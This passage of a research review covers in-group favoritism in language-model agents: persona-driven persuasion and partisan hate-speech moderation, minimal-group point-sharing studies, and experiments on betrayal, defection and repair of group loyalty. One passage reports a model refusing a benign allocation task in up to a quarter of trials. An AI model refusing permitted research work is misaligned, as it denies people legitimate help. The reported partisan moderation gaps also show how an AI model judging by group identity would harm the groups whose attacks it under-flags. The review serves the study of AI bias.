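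A speaker's identity also mattered when the listener had none. On social issues, GPT-4o with no assigned identity changed its position 66.4 percent of the time when the speaker was White and 76 to 79 percent of the time when the speaker was Black, Hispanic or Asian. Men also generally persuaded the models less often than women did. These differences can't account for the same-group preference in the table, because every group appears equally often as speaker and as listener in both averages, so the differences cancel out. In actual conversations, though, they combine with the same-group preference. After five rounds, Black agents persuaded White agents more often than the reverse in all three models, by 24 points in DeepSeek-V3.

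### Political messages

An assigned ideology can change which messages a model endorses as well as which people it believes. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) gave six small open models the identity of a left-leaning, right-leaning or typical social media user. The models rated how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Half of the tweets contained a persuasion technique, such as name-calling, a slogan, loaded language or an appeal to fear.

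| Persona | Tweets without a technique | Tweets with a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The left- and right-leaning personas gave almost the same ratings to plain tweets but differed by a full point on the manipulative ones. Extracts from news articles showed a smaller difference in the same direction. These averages don't separate messages by the side they favor, so the right-leaning persona may be easier to manipulate, or it may simply have agreed with more of the tweets that used loaded language.

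### Judging attacks on one's own side

Content moderation avoids that problem when researchers know whom each post attacks. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models play people from the far left or far right and decide whether posts were hate speech.

To find these personas, they gave each model the Political Compass Test while assigning it each of 200,000 invented descriptions, the same ones Bernardelle and colleagues used. For the political test, they kept the 200 descriptions that moved the model furthest left on economic questions and the 200 that moved it furthest right. Because they chose descriptions by their effect on the model, the descriptions needn't mention politics. A related selection also used social views, and its published left-wing examples include a socialist critic of free trade and a sports fan who doesn't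 follow college basketball.

Each persona then judged 688 Reddit posts that attack a political group. Human annotators had labeled all of them abusive, so the correct response was to flag every one. The table gives the percentage that each model flagged, averaged over four left-wing targets (liberals, communists, Democrats and left-wingers) and three right-wing ones (conservatives, Republicans and right-wingers). The averages weight the published rate for each target equally.

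| Model | Persona | Attacks on the left | Attacks on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | 43.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Left | 50.8% | 44.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Right | 39.0% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Left | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Right | 49.1% | 68.5% |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more content of every kind than right-wing personas did, including attacks on right-wingers. In the two larger models, each side was stricter than the other about attacks on its own groups. Right-wing personas in Llama 70B flagged 76 percent of attacks on right-wingers and 41 percent of attacks on left-wingers.

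Comparing the two columns within a row can mislead, because the attacks on one side may have been nastier than those on the other. But both personas judged the same posts, so comparing the left persona's gap between the columns with the right persona's removes the effect of any difference in severity. The two gaps differ by 5 points in Llama 8B, 19 in Qwen and 28 in Llama 70B. So even the smallest model has a slight partisan bias in addition to the general difference in strictness between its personas, and the bias is much larger in the bigger models.

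Model size is a plausible cause, since larger models also shift more reliably when assigned an ideology. But the evidence is weak, because only the two Llama models belong to the same family, and Civelli and colleagues chose the personas separately for each model. Llama 70B may have shown more bias partly because its personas were more extreme.

The prompt also called for partisan judgments. It instructed the model to reflect the persona's "values, biases, worldview, and sensitivity level to hateful content", and to decide whether the persona would consider the post hate speech. A model that flagged the same posts under a socialist persona as under a conservative one would have followed those instructions badly. As with the Chinese patriot in the historical disputes, the result mainly shows that the models can identify which side a character would defend. It doesn't show that a model moderating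 with a one-line political label and neutral instructions would make partisan judgments too.

The personas would look harmless to a company that checked only overall accuracy. On a general hate speech test of 10,000 posts, Llama 70B was right 78.0 percent of the time with no identity and 78.3 percent with personas from all four corners of the political compass.

The political test had no condition without a persona, so it can't show whether right-wing personas became lenient about attacks on liberals or left-wing ones became stricter. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues, 2025), a study of demographic identities, includes that baseline. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled statements about six minorities with no persona, as a member of the group in question, or as a member of a majority group.

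| Target of the statements | Hate missed by a member persona | Hate missed by an outsider persona | Hate missed with no persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 42.2% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Mexicans | 69.9% | 72.8% | 62.1% |
| Muslims | 58.6% | 61.3% | 47.8% |
| Jews | 60.2% | 60.2% | 49.5% |
| LGBTQ people | 64.9% | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Women | 59.8% | 68.5% | 45.7% |

Gemini missed the least hate speech with no persona. Both personas made it less likely to call something hateful, but the member persona missed less than the outsider persona for five of the six groups. That difference looks like sensitivity to attacks on one's own side, though some of the gaps are very small, and the one for Black people amounts to about two statements. Gajewska and colleagues recommend personas as a way to make moderation fairer, but with these simple ones, a moderator with no assigned identity would have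 protected a group better.

They also tried longer personas, with a biography based on Wikipedia articles relevant to each post. Gemini then missed less hate in most cases, but it no longer reliably missed less with personas from the targeted group than with outsiders. For example, it missed 26.7 percent of the hate against Black people with the Black persona and 17.8 percent with the White one.

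*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that models' hate speech labels also changed when the models were assigned Myers-Briggs personality types, which don't imply loyalty to any group. A model whose labels change with its persona may therefore be playing someone more or less easily offended. Group loyalty is a reasonable explanation only when the change depends on whom the post attacks, as it did in the larger models with political personas.

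## Whether a group label alone changes how agents share

Political, racial and gender identities come with known opinions and interests, so an agent that favors its own group may only be playing its assigned character. A label such as "Blue team" implies no opinions or interests, so if a model told that it is on the Blue team still gives more to other Blue agents, the label itself is having an effect, even if only by prompting the model to reproduce the results of Tajfel's experiments with schoolboys.

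### Earlier minimal-group tests

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted Tajfel's fixed choices for 64 agents in two groups. Each agent chose one of 13 pairs of payoffs for two recipients, where more for one recipient meant less for the other. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents shifted toward pairs that favored their own group. The shift appeared with all three sets of payoffs, which differed in how much the out-group lost for each point the in-group gained.

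The favoritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which suppresses an underlying bias. But the division between agents and humans isn't a minimal one. Developers train models at length on how to treat people, so the label "human" carries far more meaning than "Group A".

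Models sometimes refuse to take part. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the task, using either Tajfel's Klee and Kandinsky groups or invented groups assigned by a coin flip. With no persona, the model refused in 10 to 24 percent of trials, depending on the groups and on whether the prompt named the experiment. With a one-sentence persona, whether warm and cooperative or skeptical and independent, it refused in at most 4.4 percent. Some identities assigned to GPT-3.5 had made it refuse exam questions much more often, so a persona can make refusals more or less common.

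When the model did answer, its favoritism was modest. In trials where the prompt named the experiment and gave the model either no persona or the cooperative one, the in-group's lead was 21 to 25 percent of the points for the Klee and Kandinsky groups and 13 to 15 percent for the invented groups. The skeptical persona reduced the lead to about 8 percent. Bose puts the human figure at about 35 percent. The comparisons between conditions are shaky because the model refused more often in some than in others, and nobody knows how it would have divided the points in the trials it refused.

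In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) had twenty agents, labeled Kappa or Tilon, interact repeatedly over 500 turns. In each turn, one agent chose how to treat a randomly selected peer, for example by complimenting, cooperating with or criticizing it. Each choice changed a trust score between 0 and 1, and later prompts included those scores. Lee tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

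The agents trusted both groups about equally when the labels were hidden, but showing the labels led to higher average trust in the in-group in every model, by 0.014 in OLMo and by 0.100 in Qwen3. The agents chose about the same mix of friendly and hostile actions in both cases. When they could see the labels, they directed the friendlier actions more often at their own group, so counting only hostile actions would not have revealed this favoritism.

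Lee then limited each agent to two of the most valuable friendly actions in every ten of its turns. Theories of competition over scarce resources predict more favoritism under such limits, but the trust gap shrank in all six models. Scarcity may not have made the agents fairer, because the limit left them with fewer ways to favor anyone. The limit also didn't let an agent keep anything for itself.

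Lee's design can't show how much of the gap came directly from the label. A small early preference changes the trust scores, the scores appear in later prompts, and the agents then respond to the scores as well as to the labels.

### Eight agents and ten rounds

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, preprint, October 2026) separates the effect of a group label from the effect of what agents have seen. It covers fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and three of Anthropic's Claude models, and draws on about 4,400 simulated societies and 3.3 million model calls.

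A typical society has eight agents, named A1 to A8, in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. Chen reshuffled the names for every society. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. After each division, the agents involved receive a record of it that includes everyone's group. By the end, each agent has a log of about thirty events showing what it gave, what it received and from whom.

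Each agent then makes a series of single decisions, in separate calls, so that no decision can affect the next. The decisions come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether the prompt includes the log or shows the candidates' groups. (Some societies later went through betrayals, scandals and offers to change group.)

Chen used two versions of the decision. In the first, the agent splits ten points between the two candidates, and the prompt includes the line "you receive nothing either way". In the second, the agent can also keep points for itself. According to Chen, all the published one-shot minimal-group tests of language models used a version in which the agent could not keep points. They include another study by Lee, which found favoritism in a single allocation, and one by Yan Leng and Yuan Yuan, in which favoritism grew with model capacity.

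### Calculating the label and history effects

Let F be the points an agent gives the in-group candidate minus the points it gives the out-group candidate. It ranges from −10 to +10. The two effects are

label effect = F(no history, labels shown) − F(no history, labels hidden)

history effect = F(history, labels shown) − F(no history, labels shown)

The label effect, which Chen calls the cue effect, is the change in an agent's sharing when it sees the group names but no log. The history effect is the further change when it sees the log as well.

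For GPT-5.6 Terra, Chen reports a label effect of 9.57 and a history effect of 0.43 in the costless task. In the costly task they are 2.25 and 7.75. These are differences, but the scores behind them are easy to reconstruct. With no history and no labels, Terra has nothing to tell the two candidates apart, so F should be about 0. Adding the effects gives the other scores:

| What Terra sees | F, costless | F, costly |
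|---|---|---|
| No history, labels hidden | about 0 | about 0 |
| No history, labels shown | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| History, labels shown | 10.00 | 10.00 |

In the costless task, the label alone makes Terra give the in-group candidate about 9.8 points and the other candidate 0.2. The gap between them, F, can't exceed 10, so history can add at most 0.43, and this ceiling hides its effect. In the costly task, the label produces a much smaller gap, which leaves room for history to matter.

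Terra also reaches the ceiling in the costly task. After ten rounds, it gives all ten points to the in-group candidate, although it could have kept them all. Its history effect of 7.75 is therefore the largest it could have shown. The fall in its label effect and the rise in its history effect are the same 7.32 points, so they aren't two independent findings. Terra's favoritism was much lower in the costly task when it had no history, but no lower when it had one.

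### The other models

| Model | Costless task, label effect | Costless task, history effect | Costly task, label effect | Costly task, history effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
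| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

In the costless task, twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points. The effect shrank by about 2 to 7 points in all twelve in the costly task, where the models could keep something for themselves. In the costly task, thirteen of the fifteen models also showed a positive history effect, which was about 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of them.

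The ceiling is a convincing explanation for the small history effects in Terra and GPT-5.4 in the costless task, but a less convincing one for GPT-4.1 mini. Chen argues that history can't add much when the label alone already leads a model to give 80 to 100 percent of the points to the in-group. GPT-4.1 mini is at the bottom of that range. Its label effect was 6.23, which left nearly four points of room, yet history added only 0.42.

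Chen varied the history from 0 to 20 rounds, and more rounds generally meant more favoritism. Terra's favoritism was close to its maximum after two rounds, while favoritism in GPT-4.1 and o3 was still rising at 10 to 20. The history effect was weaker in larger societies. In GPT-4.1 mini, it fell from 5.95 points with two agents on each side to 3.49 with nine on each, perhaps because the groups became harder to track. When three agents faced nine, members of the minority showed a stronger effect (5.8 points) than members of the majority (4.3).

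### Giving less or sharing more fairly

An agent's favoritism in points can shrink because it divides its gifts more fairly or because it gives less away. An agent that keeps seven of its ten points can't favor anyone by more than three. This matters in the costly task, where most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points when there was no history.

To find out what produced the large label effect, Chen also changed one phrase at a time in the prompt where the agent could not keep any points. Removing the sentence about receiving nothing cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to 25 percent. Adding the option to keep points eliminated these splits. The agent then kept about four points, and the label effect was about 2.6.

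The other figures don't support Chen's description of the remaining points as divided almost evenly. If an agent gives away six points and the in-group candidate gets 2.6 more than the other, the two receive about 4.3 and 1.7, so the in-group candidate still gets more than 70 percent. Some of the fall in the label effect must therefore come from agents giving less rather than sharing more fairly. People behaved similarly in the Monopoly money study that Otten reviews.

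The same problem affects the history effect. Except in GPT-4.1 nano and Astra, agents with a history kept only 0 to 2.8 points. They had seen ten rounds in which everyone gave points away, and apparently learned to be generous as well as to favor their own group. The same preference can produce a larger gap in points when an agent gives more away. Comparing the in-group's share of the gifts would separate favoritism from generosity, and would probably make the label look more important than the difference in points does.

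The task in which the model has nothing to gain or lose exaggerates how much a bare label matters. Only the group names distinguish the two candidates, so favoring its own group is an easy way for the model to complete the task. Giving the model a third option makes the groups less central to the question.

### Names, labels and strangers

Agents with a log of past interactions often continued to favor their own group when Chen hid the group labels. They may have formed a lasting bias, or they may only have identified each candidate's group from the log. To find out which, Chen renamed the candidates but left the log unchanged, so the agents couldn't match them to anyone in it.

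With both the labels and the familiar names removed, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. It fell by 5.9 points in GPT-4.1 and by 10 in GPT-5.6 Luna. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 6.58 to 0.11. This was almost inevitable because an agent can't favor its group if nothing tells it which candidate belongs. The test is useful mainly because it shows that researchers who hide only the labels could mistake name recognition for a deep-seated bias.

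When the labels were visible, changing the names made no difference in 11 of the 15 models and shifted the others by at most 1.4 points. So a label was enough for most models to treat an unfamiliar candidate like someone they had played with.

Chen tested this further with two newcomers, described in one line of the log as a Square and a Circle who hadn't interacted with anyone yet. In the costly task, history raised GPT-4.1 mini's favoritism toward the newcomer from its own group by 3.49 points, almost as much as for a familiar member. The effect also extended to strangers in most of the other models. Even when the label produces little favoritism by itself, it matters because agents use it to apply their past experience with a group to its new members.

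### Scripted histories

In live play, each agent's history depends on what the models happen to do. Chen therefore also scripted the ten rounds in advance to control what the agents had seen. In one script, each group favored itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly. In a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. In a fourth, the groups generally favored themselves, but the two candidates were exceptions. The candidate from the agent's own group had given it 0 to 2 points every time, and the candidate from the other group had given it 8 to 10.

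The table shows F, the in-group candidate's lead, in the costly task. The candidates had their familiar names, but the decision prompt didn't show their groups.

| Model | Groups favor themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favors the other side | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | +5.97 | +1.15 | −5.04 | +4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | +6.42 | +0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
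| GPT-5.6 Terra | +8.96 | +0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +5.61 | +0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +5.74 | +0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After an even history, favoritism was between 0 and 1.6 points in every model. When the agent's own group had favored the out-group, agents in every model also gave more to the out-group. This is good evidence that the agents respond to what is in the log, because a model that was only reproducing the textbook result of minimal-group experiments wouldn't favor the out-group.

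In the script with the generous outsider, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favored the outsider, while the four smallest still favored their own group. Showing the group labels moved some mid-sized models back toward the in-group. GPT-4.1, for example, went from −1.62 to +0.5. A visible label can therefore outweigh a person's record when the two have nearly equal influence on the model.

### Why some models split evenly

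Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies during live play, but it favored its own group by 5.61 points after a script in which the groups favored themselves.

The difference comes from the first round. All eight agents in a society run on the same model, so if Astra opens with an even split, every agent sees seven others do the same. Each later round adds more even splits to the log, and Astra continues the pattern. Its history includes a biased group only if someone puts one there.

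To test which part of the history mattered, Chen showed agents either only their own past choices or only other agents' choices. Astra's F was 0.23 when it saw its own past favoritism and 4.96 when it saw the others' favoritism. Terra's F was 6.33 with only its own choices and 8.43 with only the others', so it continued its own pattern as well as following theirs.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 resembles Astra. It split the points evenly from the first round of live play but followed a biased script in either direction, and other agents' choices affected it more (3.63) than its own did (1.61). An audit in which copies of Astra or Sonnet played only with each other would not show how readily they adopt favoritism from other agents. In a mixed population, a few biased agents might be enough to start favoritism, though Chen didn't test that.

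Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live play, but it responded to the scripts differently. After seeing its own group favor itself, it favored its own group by only 0.83 points. After seeing its own group favor the other group, it favored the other group by 3.23, and it favored the generous outsider by 4.02. So it copied generosity toward the other group much more readily than favoritism toward its own. Chen suggests Opus has a built-in reluctance to favor its own group. Its training might well discourage such favoritism, but the experiment can't show where the reluctance comes from, and it included only eight societies in each condition.

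### Conformity or identity

Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behavior they have observed and haven't acquired a group identity. On this account, the agents use the label to generalize from what they have seen to strangers, and an individual's own record can override the label.

The reversal after the third script is the best evidence for this conclusion. An agent with a fixed loyalty to its group should favor that group at least somewhat, even when other members don't. Terra instead favored the out-group by 9 points, almost exactly as much as it had favored its own group after the first script.

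However, reciprocity could also explain much of that result. Members of the agent's own group will usually have been generous to the agent when each group favors itself, and stingy when their group favors the other side. An agent that just repaid each individual would then give more to the insider in the first case and less in the second, without following any group norm. The strong models' response to the generous outsider shows that they do track how individuals behaved.

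Reciprocity can't explain everything, because the agents also favored strangers with their own group's label, who had never given them anything. It also can't explain why Terra kept favoring its group when it saw only its own past choices. But the tests with strangers used histories from live play, in which the groups mostly favored their own members. A stronger test would introduce labeled strangers after a scripted history in which the agent's group had favored the other group. If the agent then preferred the out-group stranger, it would be following a norm about groups and not just repaying individuals.

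Conformity and identity also aren't clearly competing explanations. In self-categorization theory, people who see themselves as members of a group adopt its norms, so identity is supposed to cause conformity to the group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) likewise treats conformity among agents as dependent on identity. To separate the two, researchers would need to show an agent its own group splitting evenly and the other group favoring itself, then check which behavior it copied. Chen compares an agent's choices with everyone else's, without distinguishing between the groups.

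Conformity doesn't explain all of the favoritism. In the costly task, the label effect was still between 1.3 and 4.4 points in the twelve models that had a large one to begin with, even though those agents had no history to conform to. They may be imitating what people write about teams, or the minimal-group experiments themselves. An effect of two points out of ten is much smaller than one of nine, but over thousands of decisions it would still produce a sizable difference between groups.

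Given these results, the models are very unlikely to have a fixed, unconditional loyalty to their group. But their assigned identity could still affect them partly by determining whose behavior they copy.

### How far the results generalize

The effect sizes depend heavily on how Chen worded the prompt. Across four versions, the label effect in the costless task changed by 3 to 5 points, and writing "team" instead of "group" raised it to the maximum of 10 in GPT-5.4 and Terra. This may help explain why Bose found much less favoritism in gpt-oss-120B. The label effect was more stable in the costly task, but a plain-prose version of the prompt removed GPT-4.1 mini's history effect, which fell from 3.77 to −0.10. The nine stronger OpenAI models showed a history effect above 2 points with every wording, and Chen limits the strongest claim to them.

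The study is a single-author preprint, and 15 of its 18 models come from one company. Chen rightly treats the society as the unit of analysis, because its members share a history. But each condition used only four to eight societies, so the millions of model calls amount to far fewer independent observations.

The cost is also only nominal, because an agent's points buy nothing. *"Do the Right Thing" for Whom?* (2020) had human participants make both costly and costless divisions, with 100 points worth 50 British pence. When an agent keeps points, it shows that the model represents the decision as having something at stake, but giving them away would not deprive it of anything it can use.

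Chen's results show that a group label has a limited effect once agents have to give something up to share. But the labels, "Blue" and "Gold", mean nothing outside the game. A party or nationality might have a larger effect, because a model's training data already includes a great deal about how groups such as Democrats and Republicans treat each other.

### Costly sharing between Democrats and Republicans

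Partisan identities seem to affect costly sharing even between players with no shared history. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had simulated Democrats and Republicans play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money, if any, to give another. They used base models, gave each simulated player a long life story in interview form, and matched the players with participants in earlier human studies.

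The table compares Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, with the people in a 2019 experiment by Whitt and colleagues. It shows the average amounts given. (One of the paper's tables swaps the model's two gaps, but the amounts themselves support the ones below.)

| Giver | To own party | To other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Democrats | 4.79 | 2.63 | 2.16 |
| Real Democrats | 5.37 | 2.91 | 2.46 |
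| Simulated Republicans | 4.83 | 2.23 | 2.60 |
| Real Republicans | 4.68 | 2.35 | 2.33 |

The simulated players favored their own party about as much as real people did, even though every point they gave came out of their own share. Shorter profiles like "You are a Republican" also produced favoritism, with gaps ranging from 1.42 to 2.14 across three models in the 2019 game.

Moon and colleagues got the close match only with a prompt that included the year and repeated the player's identity during the simulation. Without these additions, Mistral's gaps in the 2019 game fell to 1.29 for Democrats and 0.99 for Republicans. In a simulation of a 2014 experiment, they were 0.66 and zero. Both human studies were also published before developers released these models, so the models' training data may include the results.

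The wording of the game's instructions affected the simulated gap more than the year did. Switching from the 2014 study's instructions to the 2019 study's widened the gap by 1.18 on average, while changing the year widened it by 0.4. The later instructions repeated the other player's party in bold at the end. The researchers suspect that this difference in wording may also explain much of the apparent growth in human partisanship between the two studies.

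They also found partisan gaps in the trust game, where the money triples on its way to the other player, who decides how much to return. These gaps are harder to interpret as favoritism, because a selfish player would also send more to someone who seemed likely to send more back. The dictator game is the better comparison with Chen's costly task because the recipient sends nothing back.

These partisan players had no record of their partners' past behavior. It would be useful to run Chen's scripted histories with party labels to see whether a generous Democrat could win over a Republican agent as easily as a generous Gold player wins over a Blue one. Moon and colleagues tested only American parties, and there seems to be no comparable study of costly sharing between agents with ethnic or national identities.

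## What moves the boundary between in-group and out-group

In the sharing experiments described so far, every agent stayed in its first group throughout. Chen also moved agents to new groups, gave them the chance to leave their group, and had members of their own group turn against them.

In most of these tests, Chen extended each agent's history beyond the ten real rounds with several alternative continuations, usually five eventful rounds followed by some neutral ones. Each agent then divided points in the costly task and answered a questionnaire, in which it rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it identified with each group. Its group identification is the rating for its own group minus the rating for the other, from −6 to +6. In some tests, an agent could also spend 3 of its 10 points to change groups, or 1 point to display its group's badge or publicly disavow a member. This allows a comparison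 between the loyalty agents report and the points they give up for it.

### A new label

To test the effect of switching groups, Chen sorted twelve agents into three groups of four. In some continuations, an agent had joined another group and then divided points between two strangers, one with its old label and one with its new label. Agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favored the stranger with the new label. GPT-5.6 Terra favored that stranger by 9.8 points out of 10.

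Chen scripted the agents' move to a new group regardless of what they had decided when offered one, so the test resembles a persona prompt, which also assigns an identity the model didn't choose. The test suggests that a new membership can replace an old one, even after ten rounds of play have reinforced the old one. But the agents played several more rounds after the move, so some of their preference for the new group may come from what they saw there rather than from the label.

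Models differed in how they treated old companions after moving to a new group. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4, o3 and GPT-6 Astra kept giving to familiar members of the old group who had been good to them, and Luna still favored them by 3.6 points. Terra, o4-mini and the GPT-4 models shifted their favoritism completely to the new group, which Terra favored over its old companions by 6 points. General ability doesn't explain this split, because Luna and Terra belong to the same generation and both had strongly favored a generous outsider over a stingy insider in the scripted histories.

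On Terra, o4-mini and GPT-5.2, agents that switched groups gave their points to the new group, but 79 to 89 percent still said they preferred the old one when asked. The new group was slower to accept them. On 11 models, an agent dividing points between an established member and a newcomer gave about 9 to the established member and 1 to the newcomer. No model punished agents for leaving.

### A free move and an invitation

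Before the scripted changes, every agent received a real offer to change groups at no cost. Agents in the richest group started with 100 to 110 points of wealth, those in the middle group with 50 to 60, and those in the poorest with 0 to 10. The prompt listed each agent's wealth next to its name. Social identity theory predicts that members of a low-status group will try to join a higher-status one when nothing stops them.

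Agents accepted almost none of the 2,304 offers. Eight of the fifteen models never accepted, and six more accepted at most 10 percent of the time. Agents in the poorest group accepted 0 to 8 percent of the time, and typically explained their refusals by saying that their companions had returned their support.

This is a weak test of the theory, however, because a poor agent that cared only about points had good reason to stay. Agents kept their own wealth when they moved, so a poor agent would have stayed poor. It would also have joined a group whose members were less generous to each other. On GPT-4.1, rich agents favored their own group by 1.2 points and poor agents by 5.5.

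An invitation from the richest other group affected some models much more. The table compares acceptance with favoritism after ten rounds of play. This favoritism is the sum of the label and history effects from the main costly experiment.

| Model | In-group favoritism after ten rounds | Accepted the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.3 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.6 | about half |
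| GPT-5.1 | 6.5 | about half |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Luna, Terra, o3, o4-mini | 8.3 to 10.0 | 0–3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 0–2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 0–2% |

Chen's explanation is that an invitation can't draw an agent away from a group that has treated it well if the model responds strongly to that treatment. The OpenAI models fit this explanation, but Sonnet and Opus don't, since they showed almost no favoritism and still refused the invitation. The older models may simply agree to requests more readily. Testing an invitation from a group that had treated the agent badly would help separate these explanations, because a model that accepted even that invitation would probably be complying with the request.

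The setting also affects whether agents leave their team. In a separate experiment with three teams, 24 to 80 percent of agents that nobody had mistreated left when they had a standing invitation, compared with 1 to 7 percent when they had none.

### Mistreatment by the agent's own group

In Chen's betrayal script, two named members of the agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along with it. Group identification fell by 3 to 9 points, from strongly positive to negative, in all fifteen OpenAI models, and 58 to 100 percent of agents said they would leave. Identification was still negative after three neutral rounds. The same reversal occurred in the three Claude models.

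On 12 of the 15 models, agents also gave far less to members of their group who hadn't attacked them. Terra's favoritism toward such members fell by 8.8 points. Agents mostly kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points and didn't give more to the other group, or to a neutral third team when there was one. Betrayal therefore weakened the old in-group without creating a new one. Agents on the three smallest models, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, wrote that they wanted to leave their group but continued giving to it.

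An attack by the other group had no consistent effect on favoritism. When the script had the other group exclude, blame and rob the agent's group for five rounds, favoritism rose by 2.4 points on GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 on GPT-5.1.

### What agents say and what they pay for

With only two teams, an agent under attack from the other team had to join its attackers to leave its own, and almost no agents said they would. When Chen added a neutral third team, 89 to 91 percent of GPT-4.1 mini agents and 23 to 30 percent of GPT-4o agents said they would leave. No GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Sol, Astra or o3 agents said they would.

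Chen then let agents in the three-team setting pay 3 points to switch teams. After neutral rounds, no agent paid on 13 of the 15 models. After their own group betrayed them, 92 to 100 percent of agents paid on 14 of the models. After another group attacked them, every agent paid on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Astra, and 30 to 72 percent paid on o3, o4-mini and the main GPT-5 models. Agents on some of these models had shown no intention of leaving when asked. Most agents who left joined the neutral team.

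Chen interprets this as hidden disloyalty, but an agent that likes its companions might still pay to leave to protect itself if staying means being robbed every round. Astra's responses fit this reading. An attack by the other group raised its stated group identification by 4.5 points, yet all its agents paid to leave when a third team was available. The two measures also differ, since agents report an intention in the questionnaire, while the paid exit offers them a specific move.

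An agent can also give up a point to disavow one member of its group while treating the other members about the same. In another set of scripts, a member of the agent's group cheated but did the agent no harm. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, 96 to 100 percent of agents gave up a point to disavow the cheater, and gave the cheater almost nothing afterward. Pride in the group fell on all 15 models, but favoritism toward its other members changed by less than a point on 14. Among the Claude models, every Haiku agent gave up a point to disavow the cheater, compared with 12 percent of Sonnet agents and no Opus agents.

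What agents paid for also depended on how the rest of the group reacted. When the others excused the cheater, disavowal fell to 44 percent on GPT-4.1, 42 percent on GPT-4o and 8 percent on o3. Yet on most models, the agents' self-reported identification with the group fell further, even as they went along with it more. A paid choice is therefore not always a better guide to attachment than a self-report.

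### One culprit or the whole team

Betrayal hurt the agent's relations with its whole group, while a scandal hurt only the cheater. One likely reason is that the whole group took part in the betrayal, at least by going along with it. A similar difference appears in teams with no group labels.

Before its group experiments, *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how much agents would pay to check a teammate's work. Four agents had to assemble a password from four puzzles. Checking a puzzle cost a coin, and a wrong password killed the agent that entered it. Three of the agents ran on the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script that made it fail in chosen games.

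When their teammate was always right, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) made 60 to 85 percent fewer checks than versions with no memory of past games. After a teammate failed once in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 percent of its checks at that teammate's puzzle, compared with 7 percent without memory. Gemini's share rose from 3 to 28 percent. The two Claude models did not change how they divided their checks, with about a quarter aimed at that teammate's puzzle.

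Chen describes the Claude pattern as re-checking the whole team. Some models may have done this because they hadn't identified the culprit, rather than because they blamed everyone. No agent ever saw the scripted teammate's wrong answer, so each had to infer who was responsible from conflicting endorsements or a failed password. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at the culprit after two failures close together, compared with 24 percent after two failures far apart, so closely spaced failures may have made the culprit easier to identify.

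### Apology, restitution and reprimand

In the group experiment, Chen compared three ways of repairing a betrayal: the attackers apologized, they returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. A fourth set of societies received no repair. The table gives the change in group identification over the fifteen rounds after the betrayal, calculated from the published scores, and the final score after a reprimand.

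| Model | Nothing | Apology | Restitution | Reprimand | Final score after reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −0.2 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +1.8 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +2.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +1.6 |
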